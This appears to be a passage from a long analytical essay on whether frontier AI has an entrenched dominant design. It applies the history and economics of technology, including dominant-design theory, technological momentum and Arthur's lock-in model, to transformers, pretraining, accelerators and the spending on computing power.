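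Moore's law is the usual example of a self-fulfilling technical prophecy, and MacKenzie complained that hardly anyone had studied what kept it going. Mollick (2006) later did, and found that the law had changed several times. Moore's 1965 forecast was about cost. Adding components to a chip divides the cost of the silicon among more of them, but also makes a flaw that ruins the chip more likely, so at any time the cost per component is lowest at some particular number of components. Moore plotted this number, found that it had doubled every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 in 1975.

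That forecast proved quite accurate. By 1975, however, chips were doing things that separate components could not, so the original cost comparison was no longer relevant. Moore gave new, technical reasons for the trend and predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years by 1980, once a new type of memory chip had exhausted designers' ways to save space. The new memory failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and the doubling slowed almost immediately. The industry also began to measure the trend by its densest memory chips and left out microprocessors, which would have fallen below the trend line.

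For roughly its first twenty years, then, people kept adjusting the law to fit the industry, and a forecast revised after an event can't have caused that event. Mollick thinks the law did later become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that foreign competition helped establish it in the industry. This supports MacKenzie's account only for the later part of the period.

The learning curve offers a rival explanation that doesn't depend on prophecy. Engineers in many industries find that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Bits&Chips, a Dutch trade magazine, reports an argument by the industry executive Wally Rhines that the cost of an electronic switch has followed one such curve from vacuum tubes through transistors to integrated circuits. If so, the trend is older than Moore's forecast. But the learning curve links cost to output, not to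 time. How soon output doubles depends on how many factories firms build, which depends on what they expect. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?* similarly distinguishes material limits on how fast people can learn to miniaturise from the demand and public pronouncements that affect the pace.

Expectations also failed to keep clock speeds rising, although chipmakers had every reason to want it.

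### Forecasts of AI scaling

AI has its own version of Moore's law. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers use more computation to train it. The relation they described is a power law with an exponent of about −0.05, which means that ten times as much computation cuts the error by about 11 percent. To predict how capable models will be in a given year, forecasters combine relations like this one with estimates of how much computation developers will buy.

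MacKenzie's argument applies much more to the amount of computation in such a forecast than to the relation between computation and error. That relation is a measurement, and believing in it does not make a model any better at prediction. The amount of computation depends almost entirely on belief. According to unofficial figures, Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power. They would hardly have done so without expecting the improvement to continue and their rivals to pay for it too. In that respect they are like the designer of the ETA10.

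Developers' beliefs about which design will win may also affect which designs get measured. Developers have to train many models of increasing size to find out how a design scales, and few will pay for this with a design they expect to lose. The dominant design can then look uniquely predictable because people have tested it much more. To find out whether another design scales as well, somebody would have to fund it generously without good evidence that it does.

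The forecast has also changed its meaning, much as Moore's law did. In 2020, scaling mostly meant larger pretraining runs. Many people now also count the computation developers use for reinforcement learning and for letting a model reason before it answers. Someone who says scaling has continued without a break may be treating several trends as one.

If expectations keep the spending going, a government or a group of large investors could slow development by convincing people that the present trajectory won't pay. Slowing development this way would be easier than redirecting it, since engineers would still need a safer design that worked.

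### "Society can bargain everything"

Dosi and colleagues give social forces a large role in shaping technology, but they reject the extreme position that technology is perfectly malleable. They find this position in two opposite schools, with some economists writing as if "money can buy everything" and some sociologists as if "society can bargain everything". They caricature the latter view by imagining people with good bargaining skills renegotiating the law of gravity.

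The two sides disagree about plasticity, meaning how far money or social pressure can alter a technology, given what people know how to do. Dosi and colleagues think plasticity is low in the short term because technical knowledge accumulates by a logic of its own. They give the example of an old dispute about why factories arose. One explanation is that powered machinery and a finer division of labour made factories more efficient, and that employers also gained tighter control of their workers and a larger share of the product. The other attributes the rise of factories only to the control and the larger share. If the second is right, people could have organised industry quite differently without losing efficiency, and perhaps still could, whereas if the first is right, the alternatives would have been less efficient.

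Few of the sociologists hold the extreme position. Bijker's remark about why machines work comes close to it, but MacKenzie and Wajcman insist that engineers shape "obdurate physical reality", and MacKenzie writes that neither markets nor societies can shape technology at will. Dosi and colleagues admit that they are drawing a caricature. More usefully, they claim that history contains both windows of opportunity for social action and binding constraints, and that scholars have to identify them case by case. That is sensible, but a government in 2026 can't use it to determine whether a window is open.

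### Technological momentum

Thomas Hughes proposed a position between the two. He studied large technological systems, such as electricity networks, in which machines, firms, laws and trained people depend on one another. In his account, society has more influence over a system while it is young, but as the system grows and more people and institutions depend on it, it influences society more and becomes harder to redirect. Hughes called this technological momentum. The idea is close to David Collingridge's dilemma, that people can easily control a technology only before they know what harm it will do.

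Hughes developed the idea in a study of hydrogenation, a way of making chemicals by combining substances with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure. A German firm that later became part of IG Farben first used it to make ammonia, and similar methods were then applied to wood alcohol and finally to making petrol from coal. Each step used what the engineers had learned from the one before, but the sequence was not simply a natural trajectory, since the American company Du Pont also made ammonia and wood alcohol this way and did not go on to petrol. Germany's government wanted a fuel supply that an enemy could not cut off in wartime. The project drew Farben closer to the Nazi state, and after the war twenty-three of its executives stood trial at Nuremberg.

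This case supports both sides. The German state could not have obtained petrol from coal so readily if Farben's engineers had not already mastered the earlier processes, as Dosi would expect. Du Pont had mastered them too but took a different direction, which is what MacKenzie and Wajcman emphasise. The two companies' histories suggest that accumulated knowledge made a next step possible and that politics determined whether anyone took it.

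Momentum describes entrenched systems well but is of little use for predicting whether they will change. Hughes gave it no unit, so it is easy to say afterwards that a system that resisted change had a lot of momentum and one that changed had little. The metaphor also allows for a system to change direction if it is pushed hard enough for long enough. It therefore supports the claim that redirection becomes harder over time, but leaves open whether anyone will make the effort.

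### Users and institutions after closure

Pinch and Bijker's approach allows closure to be undone. In the 1890s, people welcomed the car as a clean alternative to the horse, which fouled the streets. By the 1960s, new groups were calling the car a polluter, and engineers had a problem that their predecessors had not recognised. Users can also reopen the question of what a technology is for. In the 1970s, American hobbyists, some of them radicals who wanted to take computing away from armies and corporations, built their own computers with microprocessors. MacKenzie and Wajcman count personal computing as a partial success for those radicals, although Microsoft and Intel came to dominate the industry.

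The best-known application of a similar idea to AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but through people and institutions. They reject both utopian and dystopian visions of AI because these tend to treat it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

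Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the spread of those products through society. In a World Bank presentation, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a method and a code editor built on them as an example of a product. He then divides the spread of products into early adoption, when individuals make simple apps with AI, and a later stage, when people adapt more thoroughly to what it can do. Each stage has its own pace. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, adoption in areas where mistakes are dangerous runs decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators are slow to change. They also think that high scores on examinations and benchmarks measure the progress of methods but are poor predictors of economic effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend that governments aim for resilience, so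 that society can absorb unforeseen harms.

If this is right, hospitals, employers, courts and regulators will have years to decide how AI enters ordinary life, whatever design the laboratories have settled on. But these institutions mostly decide how AI is used. A hospital that refuses to let an AI system prescribe drugs may protect its patients, but it doesn't change how the next model is trained. Developers would have a reason to change their training methods only if many buyers refused and the developers lost revenue as a result.

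Slow adoption also gives less protection against the severe harms that matter most here, because those harms need hardly any adoption. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon doesn't have to wait for hospitals and courts to adopt AI, and neither does a developer that runs a new model internally, with access to the company's own systems, before releasing it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it is a weaker objection to the essay, because people's reasons for liking it are not evidence about how fast AI will spread.

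### Where the two accounts disagree

Dosi and MacKenzie agree on more than their followers sometimes suggest. Both think that nature limits what engineers can build, that social forces influence technology both early and late in its development, and that established patterns are hard to change, though they disagree about why.

MacKenzie argues that expectations and interests largely sustain a technological trajectory. If that is right, people would soon begin to abandon the present approach to AI once every developer, investor and government stopped expecting it to keep improving. If Dosi is right, engineers would still know how to improve the present design and not much about any other, so they might well go on improving it for years, with less money, until somebody had built up comparable knowledge of another design.

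The evidence for social shaping is strongest for changes that reuse what engineers already know, as with the two countries' missiles and the two companies' chemicals, and weaker for a move to a different paradigm. Clancy (2022), in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, reaches a similar view from research on innovation. He thinks policy can probably have a big effect on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but suspects that the major paradigms tend to turn up sooner or later anyway.

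The two camps mostly agree about steering within the design. They disagree mainly about replacing it, and in particular about how long engineers would need to become as good at working with a different one.

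## Whether frontier AI has a dominant design

Premise 1 of the pessimistic argument holds that frontier AI has a dominant design. Developers have built on the same kind of network since about 2018, but nearly every year they have changed how they train it or what they attach to it. Scholars who study cars and computers have found the same mixture of stability and change, and had to refine the concept of a dominant design to account for it.

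### The theory of dominant designs

The business scholars William Abernathy and James Utterback developed the concept of a dominant design in the 1970s, largely from the history of the car. Utterback explains their model in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*. A new industry starts in a fluid phase, in which a few firms sell crude, expensive products to buyers who are still finding out what they want. The firms redesign these products often, using skilled workers and general-purpose tools. Rising sales then lead them to overhaul production. Once a dominant design emerges, the industry enters its "specific" phase, in which a handful of firms sell similar products and compete on price. Their equipment fits the product so closely that changing either is expensive.

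In the model, firms therefore shift from product innovation (changing what they sell) to process innovation (changing how they make it), and eventually both become incremental.

Anderson and Tushman (1990), in *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs*, turned this sequence into a cycle. A breakthrough sets off an "era of ferment" in which rival versions compete. One version becomes dominant, and firms make small improvements to it until another breakthrough restarts the cycle. In the histories of cement, glass and minicomputers, Anderson and Tushman found that a single standard generally followed a breakthrough unless patents interfered. The original version of the breakthrough never became the standard, and the winning design lagged behind the best that engineers could do at the time.

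Anderson and Tushman counted a design as dominant if it took more than half of new sales and kept that share for at least four years. They thought people could identify one only in retrospect. *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (Murmann and Frenken, 2006) reviewed this and other definitions and found that scholars disagreed even about what to count. Abernathy had dated one dominant design to 1902, when the internal combustion engine beat steam and electric motors, and another to the 1930s, when the V-8 became the usual form of that engine. Both can be right, because a car is a nested hierarchy of parts, each of which can go through its own cycle.

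Murmann and Frenken separate core components from peripheral ones by their pleiotropy, a term from genetics for the number of traits that one gene affects. A core component has high pleiotropy, meaning that changing it alters many of the things users care about. Such a change will probably make at least one of them worse, so once engineers have settled on a core component, they tend to leave it alone and work on the rest. This leaves them far fewer designs to consider. The designers of early gliders faced nine choices, such as the number and shape of the wings, which together allowed 12,960,000 designs. Settling the first four leaves 6,000. For Murmann and Frenken, a dominant design exists when most products share the same core components, and dominance is a matter of degree.

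By these standards, a layer of frontier AI is entrenched if most leading developers have used it for at least four years and researchers mostly improve or build on it instead of trying to replace it.

### Neural networks and the transformer

All the leading developers train neural networks by gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting the weights after an error. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), deep learning had overtaken older statistical methods in tasks such as machine translation by 2015. This layer of the design easily passes the tests of share and duration. It is also the most important layer to an overseer, because it is why nobody can read a system's rules of behaviour in its code.

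When the transformer was introduced in 2017, most language systems used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. A transformer takes in the whole text in a single pass, so developers can train on entire documents at once and use thousands of chips in parallel.

Utterback cites signs, proposed by George White, that might help firms recognise a dominant design early. Such a design tends to remove a basic technical constraint without imposing a harsh new one, and it makes improvements in other parts of the system more valuable. The transformer clearly made such improvements more valuable, since it gave developers a use for far more chips and data. But it also imposed a new constraint. Its attention step compares each fragment of text with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation that step requires.

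The transformer of 2017 had an encoder, which read a sentence in one language, and a decoder, which wrote it in another. Most later language models kept only the decoder, which fits Anderson and Tushman's finding that the first version of a breakthrough doesn't become the standard. The decoder's overall structure has changed little since, though engineers have replaced its method of encoding word order, its form of attention and the function that each unit computes. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka compares GPT-2 (2019) with DeepSeek V3 (2024) and Llama 4 (2025) and remarks on how similar they are.

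The largest change since then is the mixture of experts. Engineers split part of each layer into many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each fragment of text. Kimi K3, one of the strongest downloadable models, has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion at a time. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* reports that every major open-weight model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 is a transformer of this kind. The fact sheets in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* support this. Among its 31 newest entries, dated from late August to late November 2026, 26 use a mixture of experts, and the five that don't are all small. (Some of the entries are variants of one another.)

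Eight of the 31 models are hybrids like Solar Open 2, which replace attention in more than half of their layers with a mechanism that uses less memory. One such mechanism is the state-space layer, which keeps a running summary of fixed size, much as recurrent networks did. Tencent's Hy4, which uses attention in all 78 of its layers, stores about 93 kilobytes for each fragment of text it has read, while a somewhat smaller hybrid that extends the Ling 3.0 series stores about 10. All 31 models still use attention in at least some layers.

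Developers can even swap the attention mechanism in a finished model. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro keeps 69 of K3's layers and replaces the form of attention in the other 24. Its developers trained K3 further instead of building a new model from scratch. Improvements also spread quickly between firms. DeepSeek's method of attending only to selected parts of a text appeared in Zhipu's GLM-5 in February 2026, and by November Tencent and Mistral were using versions of it.

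Other experiments alter the structure more. Three of the 31 models run some of their layers more than once for each fragment, and a fourth brings back an encoder. Diffusion language models go further. They start with a text of blanks or noise and fill in many positions at once over several rounds, rather than writing from left to right. Google demonstrated an experimental model of this kind, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. But the network inside a diffusion language model is usually still a transformer, and Raschka's gallery doesn't label any of the 31 recent models as a diffusion model.

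These counts cover only models whose architecture is public, which excludes the flagships of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Researchers change employers so often that word would probably get out if one of these companies had dropped the transformer altogether, but a hybrid could easily go unnoticed.

### Pretraining, reasoning and agents

Large-scale pretraining has been standard for language models since about 2018. Models still learn by predicting the next fragment of text, though developers have changed the amount and kind of data. Researchers were surprised that a model trained this way on enough text could do a wide range of tasks it had not been specifically trained for, so they stopped building a separate system for each task. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) concludes that developers have changed the basic network less than its size, its training data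 and the steps they take to make it behave as intended.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning is much newer. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model of this type, in September 2024, and the other leading developers soon followed. The practice is therefore common enough to count as a dominant design but has not yet lasted long enough. Developers also carry it out differently. Some take part of the reward from another model that applies written principles. The developers of K2-Horizon merged separate specialist models, which is one of several ways to organise the work.

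Rewards don't fit Murmann and Frenken's theory well. Changing the reward can affect almost everything a user notices about a model, so by their definition it has high pleiotropy, and developers should be reluctant to change it. Yet they revise their rewards for each new model, probably because a failed change wastes a training run rather than a factory, and they can test the result before anyone buys it. The theory is based mostly on physical products, so it may exaggerate how hard it is to change some core parts of software.

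Agents are the least settled layer, since developers keep rearranging what they connect to the model. But the interfaces between the parts may settle before the parts do. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. Murmann and Frenken count interfaces as possible core components, since a fixed interface lets engineers vary what is on either side.

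### Accelerator chips

Developers train and run frontier models on accelerators, chips that carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processors lead the market, and Google and Amazon design their own alternatives. These chips differ in detail but suit the same kind of computation, and developers have relied on them throughout the transformer's history. A model design that suits the available chips has an advantage over one that doesn't, an effect known as the "hardware lottery".

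Utterback points out that one firm's product is often part of another's production process. A better accelerator is therefore a product innovation for Nvidia but a process innovation for OpenAI, which uses it as manufacturing equipment.

### Where the research effort goes

Frontier AI shows signs of both the fluid and the specific phase. A few firms dominate, their equipment is specialised and expensive, and much of their research aims to lower costs, as the hybrids do. Yet the products still change fast, and developers compete on performance at least as much as on price. They also keep changing what they mean by performance, most recently from answering questions to completing long tasks. *Interaction of design hierarchies* (Clark, 1985) treats ill-defined performance criteria as a mark of the fluid phase.

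The nested view explains this. Engineers have settled the core, which frees them to experiment with what they build on it. Murmann and Frenken describe the same pattern in the car industry, where engineers agreed on petrol engines, steering wheels and metal bodies, then improved lamps, seats and fuel inlets.

AI since 2019 has improved very quickly on a nearly constant core. This looks more like the pattern Murmann and Frenken describe in the wider literature, where most rapid improvement has followed well-defined trajectories, than the one Anderson and Tushman found in their three industries, where eras of ferment accounted for most of the technical progress. Some people take the speed of AI progress as a sign that its design can't be settled yet, and Anderson and Tushman's finding gives them some support.

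### Google DeepMind's assumption

Google DeepMind plans its safety research on the assumption that the current paradigm will remain the main route to more capable AI for the foreseeable future (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*). The paper defines this paradigm as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capabilities, and finding algorithms that do so more efficiently. The definition also includes tools and agents, but it doesn't mention the transformer.

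Shah and colleagues consider two ways they could be wrong. The first is that progress within the paradigm might stall before AI becomes dangerous. They reply that more computation, more data and better algorithms have driven progress so far, that these trends could plausibly continue at recent rates until 2030, and that they should keep making AI more capable. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, twice the rate at which mobile phones spread at their fastest. Drawing on a study by Jaime Sevilla and others, they think a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's will be technically feasible by 2030, though it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

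The other possibility is a paradigm shift. They argue that any newcomer would start far behind in money and expertise, that investors have little reason to fund alternatives while the present approach keeps producing results, and that no alternative they know of shows similar promise. They admit that the rising cost of scaling gives investors a reason to look for something cheaper. They call their case "not decisive" because history contains many paradigm shifts, and accept that a shift would make many of their safety plans inappropriate.

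This is a reasonable basis for planning over five years, and Shah and colleagues don't claim much more. The assumption is also safer than it sounds because their definition is broad. Their examples of what would violate it are systems that hardly learn at all and computer emulations of human brains. Almost any neural network trained at scale in the next decade would count as a continuation.

### LeCun and the rival programmes

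Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known critic of this consensus from inside the field. He thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because text carries too little information about the physical world and because predicting the next word isn't planning. In a 2022 position paper, he proposed a machine that would learn a model of the world, largely from video, and use it to predict the results of possible actions. Most details of a scene are unpredictable and unimportant, so the machine would predict an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every pixel.

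This programme has produced working systems. In 2025 researchers at Meta, including LeCun, trained a network, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements, such as picking up objects, in laboratories that were not in its training data. LeCun left Meta around the end of that year to start a company devoted to the approach.

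He has also argued that errors accumulate as a language model writes. If each fragment has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* fragments stays correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand and *n* is 10,000, that chance is less than one in 20,000. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from them. But models trained to reason often correct mistakes partway through an answer, and agents can test their code by running it. Agents now complete programming tasks far longer than 10,000 fragments, which would almost never happen if those assumptions held.

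Other researchers want to replace different parts of the current approach. Richard Sutton and David Silver argued in a 2025 essay that agents should learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human data. François Chollet, a critic of relying on scale alone, founded the company Ndea to combine neural networks with an automated search for short programs.

These programmes keep much of the existing core. LeCun, Sutton and Silver would all still train neural networks at scale, and V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers. LeCun is working within the current paradigm as Shah and colleagues define it, but if the design includes pretraining on text, he wants to replace it. Chollet's proposal departs further, though it also uses trained networks.

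Recent results have weakened the case that the present approach can't handle novelty. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that strong learning during use, rather than during training, might require significant architectural innovation, because developers had given up some capacity for step-by-step computation to train transformers efficiently in parallel. They cited ARC-AGI, a benchmark by Chollet and others that was meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, as a test of this kind of learning. The benchmark's third version, released in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best frontier model scored about 0.5 percent at release. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 percent with a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing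 what the model keeps in its context.

The difference between the two September scores came from software around the model, so at least part of what looked like a limit of the network was a limit of the agent built on it. The cause of the rest of the improvement is harder to identify. OpenAI hasn't published Astra's architecture, so outsiders can't rule out that it contains the kind of innovation Shah and colleagues had in mind. Games on a screen are also a poor test of LeCun's main claim, which is about the physical world. A household robot that learned new chores as quickly as a person would be better evidence, whichever design it used.

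### Which layers are entrenched

Gradient-trained networks, large-scale pretraining and parallel accelerators meet every test for a dominant design, and even LeCun's programme would keep them in some form. The transformer also meets them if hybrids that keep some attention layers count as transformers. Transformers in the stricter sense, with full attention in every layer, are becoming less common among open-weight models. Developers are still trying out forms of attention, methods of rewarding reasoning and ways of building agents, and may well settle on practices different from today's.

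Premise 1 therefore holds for the core, the trained network, but not for much of what developers build on it. If a government wanted different rewards, or agents with narrower permissions, developers would have to change layers they already revise with each release. If it wanted systems whose rules people could read in the code, developers would have to give up the trained network, which none of the leading firms is preparing to do.

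## How increasing returns lock a design in

Premise 2 of the pessimistic argument is that developers would not leave the trained network for a better design, because each developer who adopts a design makes it more attractive to the next, until even a better one can't compete. Developers may instead be keeping the trained network simply because they know of nothing better, in which case they would switch when something better came along.

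To show how this can happen, the economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers don't care which side of the road they use. Eventually one side happens to get ahead and everybody joins it. A dog running into the road early on could permanently determine which side that is. Economists usually cite the final version of the paper, published in 1989.

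### Arthur's model

In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People choose between them in turn, each when their old machine wears out, and keep what they choose. Half of them (type R) prefer A for their own reasons, and the other half (type S) prefer B. Each technology improves with use, so it becomes worth more to everyone as more people adopt it. An observer knows all of this but not the order in which the two types will choose, which represents the accidents of history.

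Suppose *x* people have adopted A and *y* have adopted B. For someone of type S, A is worth *a* + *sx* and B is worth *b* + *sy*, where *a* and *b* are the values before anyone has adopted either, *b* is the larger, and *s* is the value each past adopter adds. This person chooses A when it is worth more than B, which happens once A's lead, *x* − *y*, exceeds (*b* − *a*)/*s*. That threshold is the strength of the person's original preference for B divided by the value of one more adopter. The same calculation gives the lead B would need to win over type R.

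If each type's own preference is worth 2 and each past adopter adds 0.1, the critical lead is 20. Up to that point, everyone follows their own preference, so each adopter is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Once A leads by 21, people who prefer B choose A as well, and the lead grows with every adopter from then on. Because the lead moves at random until then, either A or B is certain to get 21 ahead eventually, which takes 441 adopters on average (21 squared). Early luck matters a lot, since A has a 74 percent chance of winning once it leads by 10. These odds come from a standard problem in probability, which *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* identifies as "gambler's ruin".

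Popularity can also make a technology worse. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as builders use up the best sites for dams. When this happens, people turn to whichever technology is behind, and in the model each ends up with about half the market.

A government that wants to rescue B after lock-in has to offer a subsidy large enough to offset A's popularity. When A leads by 50 users, its greater popularity is worth 5 to each new user. People of type S value B's own qualities at 2 more than A's, so a subsidy of 3 makes them indifferent and anything above 3 wins them over. At a lead of 500, it takes a subsidy of 48 to make them indifferent. Because the gap keeps widening, any fixed subsidy fails if it comes too late.

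Even the right subsidy for type S only stops A's lead from growing steadily. Type R still chooses A, so the lead goes back to rising and falling at random. To reverse it, the government must also pay type R adopters, who each need 7 when A leads by 50 and 52 when A leads by 500. If the government pays each adopter just enough to choose B until B leads by 20, the total cost averages about 150 from a lead of 50 and about 12,500 from a lead of 500. The second lead is ten times as large and costs about 85 times as much to reverse.

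These numbers depend on returns that keep rising. Arthur notes that two technologies can share the market if further use eventually stops improving them. If each design stopped improving after its first 100 adopters, A's popularity would be worth at most 10, and a subsidy of 8 would be enough for type S no matter how large A's lead was.

Differences between users can also preserve a rival. Cotton manufacturers used two kinds of spinning machine side by side until the 1920s, because the less efficient kind could handle more grades of cotton. The model also leaves out technology owners, who can lose money for years in the hope of a later profit, as AI investors do.

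### Why popularity alone is not enough

A technology whose popularity attracts new users does not always end up with the whole market. The Polya urn, a classic example in probability theory, illustrates this. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. A ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour, and the process repeats. Every red ball drawn makes red more likely next time, yet the share of red balls settles at a random value between 0 and 100 percent. From this starting point, every value in between is equally likely.

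Suppose that 60 of the 100 balls in the urn are red. The next draw raises the red share to 61/101 with probability 0.6 and otherwise lowers it to 60/101. The expected share is still exactly 60 percent, so the share has no tendency to drift. Each new ball also changes the share less as the urn fills, so the swings die away.

In the standard urn model, a colour's share can settle at any value. Castaldi and Dosi recognise this in *The Grip of History and the Scope for Novelty*, although earlier in the essay they wrongly describe the urn as ending in a single colour. A monopoly requires stronger feedback, in which the leader's chance of attracting the next adopter exceeds its current share. In Arthur's model, that chance jumps from one half to certainty when the lead passes a critical point.

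If AI researchers chose designs in proportion to each one's current share of research, as in the urn model, a rival with 2 percent of the effort would tend to keep about 2 percent and might be ready when it was needed. Under Arthur's stronger feedback, the rival would get no new researchers. Evidence that developers copy popular designs is consistent with both models.

### The typewriter keyboard

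In 1985, the economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the textbook case of lock-in. Early typewriters jammed when the bars carrying the letters collided. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes reduced the problem in 1873 by rearranging the keys so that in most words the bars came from different directions. Remington then made about a thousand of the machines. Employers bought the keyboard that typists already knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. The layout stayed even after later machines no longer jammed. August Dvorak's 1932 keyboard was reportedly 35 percent faster but never caught on.

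The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard was poor. Much of it came from trials that involved Dvorak, and a 1956 trial for the US government found no case for retraining typists. They also doubted that a large, known inefficiency could last, because if retraining paid for itself quickly, an employer or manufacturer could have paid for the lessons and kept some of the gain. In later work they accepted that history affects which technology people use, but counted this as a market failure only if people had passed up an improvement they could have recognised and afforded at the time.

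Castaldi and Dosi think this comes close to assuming that whatever happened was for the best, because rational people wouldn't have allowed anything worse. David (2000) responds differently in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*. A process is path-dependent if its long-run outcome depends on its own history, and David insists that the outcome need not be inefficient. For example, Arthur's drivers are locked in to one side of the road but lose nothing by it.

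The critics have the stronger argument about the keyboard. If Dvorak's layout is only slightly faster, we can learn little from QWERTY's survival about whether people would put up with a much worse design. But the critics' argument that entrepreneurs can profit by moving people to a better design is weaker for AI safety. Whoever pays for a typist's lessons can share in the gain from faster typing. If a safer AI design prevents a catastrophe, most of the people who benefit are not customers, so entrepreneurs can't charge them.

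### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power, the subject of a 1990 study by Robin Cowan, is a case with higher stakes. In the 1950s engineers were developing reactors cooled by ordinary ("light") water, by heavy water and by gas, and nobody knew which would produce the cheapest electricity. The US Navy wanted a compact engine for submarines and chose light water, which gave American industry several years of experience with it. When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, it used the navy's technology to build one at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957. In the 1960s American manufacturers sold light-water plants at fixed prices, often at a loss, expecting their costs to fall as they built more. France gave up its gas-cooled design in 1969. Light-water reactors now make up more than four-fifths of the world's power reactors.

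The case for lock-in is stronger for nuclear reactors than for the keyboard, because reactor builders learn from each plant and the early orders came from the US Navy, which needed small reactors for submarines much more than a city would. But it is hard to show that a rival design would have been better than light water, since none received as much development. Sceptics can point to Britain, which kept building gas-cooled reactors. One of these, Dungeness B, took nearly twenty years to produce any power, and Britain later bought a light-water plant.

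Canada developed a heavy-water reactor with government support and still bases its nuclear industry on that design, which is evidence against total lock-in. Arthur's model does not include an adopter like a state, which is large and patient enough to order a series of plants and pay for the learning itself.

### Money and data centres

Much of the literature on lock-in concerns products that are worth more to each user when others have them too. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of track gauge, which benefits a railway more when more of its neighbours use the same one. In frontier AI, the increasing returns come mainly from the supply side. Customers of AI companies gain little from others using the same design, and a firm that buys answers from a transformer could switch to another kind of network without rewriting much of its software.

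The largest sums are for computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI have together promised to pay about $1.6 trillion for it, by the unofficial tally given earlier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Spending on this scale favours developers who already have many customers, because training a model costs the same however many people use it. Revenue from those customers helps to pay for the next model, although outside investors still supply most of the money. The same paper cites an estimate that revenue has roughly tripled each year.

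If capacity grows 3.3-fold in a year, about 70 percent of it is less than a year old at the end of that year. If this growth continues, most of the chips that will tie developers to the present design in late 2027 have not yet been installed. For now, contracts and plans for future data centres matter more than existing data centres, and people can cancel plans. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. This opposition may have slowed AI a little, but it did not change AI's design.

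Large training runs also benefit more from the methods researchers keep finding to achieve the same result with less computation. According to a study by Hans Gundlach and others, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, these methods reduce the computation needed for pretraining by a factor of about 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. This may be partly because developers were paying for large runs, so researchers looked for methods that suited those runs. If so, someone testing a new design on a small budget would start with methods that were developed for large runs and may suit small ones less well.

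### The hardware lottery

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" for the advantage that ideas gain from suiting the existing software as well as the existing chips. Neural networks lacked this advantage for decades. Researchers had the main training method by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow to show what large networks could do. Then researchers found that graphics processors, developed for video games, were good at the multiplications that networks need. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team trained a similar network on a few machines with graphics processors.

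Chipmakers have since adapted their products to transformers. Nvidia's accelerators have included circuits intended for them since 2022, and programmers have spent years tuning software for the operations they use. A new operation runs slowly until someone tunes the software for it too. Mamba's designers had to write special code to make it, the best-known state-space model, fast on graphics processors. For the second version, in 2024, they reformulated the model to rely more on matrix multiplication, which these chips do best, and this made it more like the transformers it was meant to replace.

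The tuned software is hard to value, but the growth in chips gives some idea of the incentive to tune it. A 10 percent speedup to a standard operation applies to more than three times as much computing capacity a year later. The same speedup to an operation that hardly anyone uses is worth almost nothing.

### Staff and benchmarks

Total staff at the frontier developers doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, according to estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues. At least half of their staff at the end of each year had therefore joined during that year. Newcomers learn the methods their colleagues use, which spreads the present approach quickly, but they have had little time to forget any others they knew.

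The companies' knowledge is harder to replace than their people. By one estimate, about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other work whose results did not directly enter a released model. Developers of a rival design would need to run their own experiments, so catching up would cost far more than a single training run.

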